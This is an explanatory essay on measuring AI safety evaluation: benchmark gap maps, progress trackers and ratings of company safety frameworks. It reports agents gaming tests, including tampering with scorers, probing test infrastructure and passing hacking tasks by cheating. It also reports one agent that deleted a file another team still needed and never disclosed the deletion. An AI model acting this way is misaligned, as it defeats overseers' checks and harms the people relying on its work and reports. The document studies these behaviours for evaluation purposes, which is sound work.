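Both maps are now three years old, and they can only show gaps in testing for the harms they list. The closest heading for an AI agent that breaks into a government website is human autonomy, which includes escaping human control, but the example given there is a trusted chatbot that nudges a person into unsafe behaviour. Someone could have filled that cell with chatbot tests without learning anything about agents.

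### From tests that exist to tests that people report

Many safety tests are rarely used. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024.

The EvalEval Coalition's study of social impacts, described earlier, therefore mapped what developers and outsiders had reported. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers' staff, and attribute different gaps in reporting to different causes. Privacy and data labellers' working conditions are hard to measure, and even willing developers lack accepted methods. Companies had, however, reported environmental impacts before and then stopped. One employee called bias "something we downplay" and cited the political climate. Offensive content received the most consistent attention, which interviewees attributed to companies'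 fear for their reputations.

Outside evaluators mostly test popular models, first American ones and then Chinese ones. A less popular model may be just as risky but have no recorded test results.

The study also shows that a trend can be misleading when the things being measured change. Developers' average grade for reporting on bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, but the first figure covers 22 models and the second covers 11 different ones. Companies are unlikely to have reformed in three months. Comparing successive models from one company is more reliable. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study.

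### Why a full cell may hold a poor test

There were 83 tests for representation harms in 2023, but their coverage was narrow. Sixty examined only text, and 17% measured whether a model linked occupations with men or women. Several tests of discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour, so they missed disability, age, religion and class.

Rauh and colleagues traced part of this narrowness to the reuse of benchmarks. Researchers built Winogender and WinoBias to study how models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their narrow scope suited that purpose, but others then used them to measure bias in general, and they became standard measures of discrimination. The idea was later copied for image generators.

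Filling an empty cell quickly can create the same problem. An evaluator can transcribe a voice model's speech and run a text test on the transcript, but the transcript loses sarcasm and can't show that the model was imitating a real person's voice.

Assessing a risk can also require testing both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found that most companies reported either capability tests or safeguard tests, but not both. Weak safeguards may be dangerous in a strong model but not in a weak one, so neither test is enough on its own.

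A count of tests leaves all this out. A more useful map would record, for each cell, the best available test, which part of the harm it covers, and when someone last ran it on a current model.

### Four kinds of progress

A gap map describes a single point in time, whereas progress reports repeat a measurement over time. They can track what models can do, how safely they behave, how well people test them, or how companies manage risk. METR's time horizons track capability, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, tracks safety. Evaluation Cards tracks the reporting side of test quality. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the policies in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks.

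| Subject | Series | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR's time horizons | 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol | Changes greatly with the rule for cheating; unreliable for very long tasks |
| Safety | Gray Swan's reward-hacking test | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs | Only 25 scenarios, all given equal weight |
| Quality of testing | Evaluation Cards | 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting in the published audit | Measures disclosure, not soundness |
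| Company conduct | Stelling and colleagues' rating | 34% to 8%, with a median of 18% | Grades written promises, not practice |

### Keeping a series going when the test changes

A test that tracks capabilities over time has to change as models improve, because the old tasks become too easy. When METR changed both the tasks and the software for Time Horizon 1.1, it retested earlier models.

| Model | Old version | New version |
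|---|---|---|
| P, released a year before Q | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |
| Q | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| R, the newest | Not tested | 12 hours |

On the new version, the time horizon grew 2.4 times from Q to R. Without the retests, a reader would compare Q's 4 hours on the old version with R's 12 on the new one and conclude that it had tripled. Multiplying the old results by a fixed factor couldn't replace the retests, because the new version lowers P's result and raises Q's. The new version also makes the past trend steeper, with the horizon doubling about every 4.5 months from P to Q instead of every 6.

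Retesting should include both weak and strong models. If the tasks and the software change together, retesting measures only their combined effect. Running the old tasks on the new software first would separate the two effects. A model can't be retested once its developer has withdrawn it, so its individual answers are worth keeping.

Without such a link, the two gap maps are hard to compare. The number of tests for representation harms rose from 83 to 95, and the share about gender and occupation rose from 17% to 23%. But the search had changed, and the second count explicitly included toxicity, so these increases may not mean that the field became larger and narrower.

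### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method of one benchmark, which measures reward hacking in ordinary work. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

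OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%.

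Each rate is the average of the rates in the 25 scenarios:

*R = (1/25) · Σ r(i)*

A model that cheated once in five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score exactly 0.8%. At the other end, 62.8% could mean that a model cheated in most runs everywhere, or that it nearly always cheated in 16 scenarios and almost never in nine. In the second case, the standard error for similar tasks in general would be about

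*√( 0.628 × 0.372 / 25 ) ≈ 0.097*

or 9.7 points. The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 could then easily be due to the choice of scenarios. The gap between either of them and GPT-6.2 Astra could not.

The average also gives every scenario the same weight, whether the agent deleted a colleague's file or did something trivial. A low rate can still mean frequent cheating if the agent does many tasks. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks and does 100 independent tasks a day has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once that day.

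The choice of denominator matters for safeguards too. In Gray Swan's red-teaming contest in November, 2.8% of attempts broke a model's safeguards, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once.

Gray Swan tests all the developers' models itself, which makes the results easier to compare. But it keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't check them for faults. On 2 December it also added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be Gray Swan's own product.

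Other testers have published very different cheating rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks. Some of the difference between GPT-5.4's 14.1% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may be real improvement, but the two figures can't show how much because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

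It is also uncertain how well small cheats predict larger problems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the claim in its title. InternetUA mentions supporting Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That is a good reason to track cheating, but it doesn't establish that a model with a cheating rate of 4% is less dangerous than one with a rate of 8%.

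### Rating tests and companies

Evaluation Cards can track progress because its software can repeat the same checks whenever new results arrive. Besides the missing settings described earlier, Reuel and colleagues found that nobody had filled in two of its fields for any benchmark. One field links to a plan registered before the test, and the other records whether the benchmark is still maintained or has been superseded, which would give users the retirement notice that benchmarks currently lack. Both fields were probably too new for their emptiness to mean much, but it would be a clear sign of progress if people started filling them in. English-language benchmarks and leading models are overrepresented in the collection, so its averages don't describe testing everywhere.

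The rating of company policies covers 12 frameworks published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI adapted 65 criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They published a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion. If *w(c)* is the weight of criterion *c* and *s(p, c)* is company *p*'s score on it, then

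*company's score = Σ w(c) · s(p, c)*

*peer ceiling = Σ w(c) · max s(p, c)*

where the maximum is taken over all the companies. The ceiling is 54%, three times the median of 18%, so a typical company could improve a lot by copying its rivals. The gap is widest for governance, with a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 companies got nothing for internal audit. For risk analysis even the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

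Some companies had weakened their policies in revision and had not explained why. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

The rating measures whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. One of the raters had helped write the risk-management framework behind the criteria, so another team might have chosen different criteria. The scores date from December 2025, and companies have had a year to revise their policies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than these documents, with 33 indicators in six areas, but it covers the policies in less depth.

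### When one measure stands in for another

More capable models often do better on tests labelled "safety" simply because they know more or follow instructions better. *Safetywashing* (2024) found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of general ability, and recommended that every new one report its correlation with capability. If the correlation across models is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9²). A company could then report higher safety scores each year just by making its models more capable.

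A company's grade also cannot replace tests of its individual models, because models from the same company can behave very differently. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Better testing can also make models look worse. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, later audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under normal instructions involved cheating. The first figure is a share of logs and the second a share of passes, and the models differed too. But part of the increase probably came from closer inspection, so a tracker that switched to the stricter audit partway through would show a rise in cheating even if the models' behavior had not changed.

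### Saturation and the pull of a score

A high score doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, because models can pass tasks by cheating. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 called Cybench "saturated" based on pass rates near 100%, without an audit for cheating. In his tests, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. His results don't show that Opus 4.6 cheated, but evaluators should read the successful runs before they retire a test as too easy.

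Safety tests can saturate at the bottom of the scale. The best models on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test already scored close to zero when the tracker launched. A tester would need about 5,800 independent runs of each model to reliably distinguish a cheating rate of 0.8% from one of 0.4%, according to Miller's formula for comparing models. Harder scenarios would need fewer runs. The old ones are still worth running occasionally, because a later model could do worse on them. Reuel and colleagues plan to add a live saturation index to Evaluation Cards to warn users when a benchmark is close to its limit.

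Published scores also influence developers. Stelling and colleagues hope that ratings will embarrass companies into better practice. This is plausible, since companies care about hiring and about regulators' opinion of them. But a company can raise its rating by adding a few paragraphs to its policy. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because vague promises are harder to break and the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

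For models, developers may remove the behaviour that testers count and leave the rest. Kouremetis saw something similar without any training. When he told models not to cheat and threatened them with automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A tracker that counted only web searches would have exaggerated the improvement. Keeping scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, is only a partial defence. A tracker also needs new scenarios, and people need to read the transcripts for unfamiliar tricks.

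### What a gap statement should contain

Every evaluation leaves cells empty, and its report can disclose them in a gap statement. For each gap, readers need to know at least what nobody tested, why, who could test it, and by when. The institute that tested Model A's safeguards against helping with hacking, in the invented example used earlier, might write:

| Not tested | Why | Who could test it | By when |
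|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken requests | The institute has only written prompts | The institute, with recorded speakers | March 2027 |
| The model's hacking ability without safeguards | The developer did not supply a version that never refuses | A government institute with deeper access | Before the next major release |
| Whether the model helps real novices | This needs a controlled trial, which the institute cannot afford | A university, with public money | December 2027 |
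| Misuse since release | Only the developer has the usage records | The developer | Every three months |

The statement should include the reason each test has not been run, because the remedy depends on it. If no method exists, research is needed. If testers lack access, they need a contract or a law that grants it, and if they lack money, they need a funder. The statement should also disclose when a company could run a test but has chosen not to. Tests with secret results belong in a separate list, since at least someone knows those results.

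The person named should be able to do the work, and the date should be realistic. Apollo Research warned in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good safety tests exist and underestimate how long it takes to develop more. It is therefore better to give a date for a first pilot than an optimistic date for a finished test. Stelling and colleagues found that company policies often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

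A list of everything nobody has tested would be endless, so evaluators should work from a published list of harms and mark each one as tested, partly tested or untested. They should also say how they looked for harms missing from the list, since companies scored poorly on that. If a very specific entry could direct attackers to an unguarded spot, evaluators can name the general area in the public version and share the details only with the developer and the government.

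Gray Swan could easily add a statement of what it has not tested to its tracker. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 of the 78 models that the tracker has reports on. A customer choosing one of the other 58 would want to know whether Gray Swan plans to test it, cannot get suitable access, or considers it too old to matter. If a promised date passes without a result, the next edition should show the original date beside the new one, so that readers can see how long the test has been delayed.
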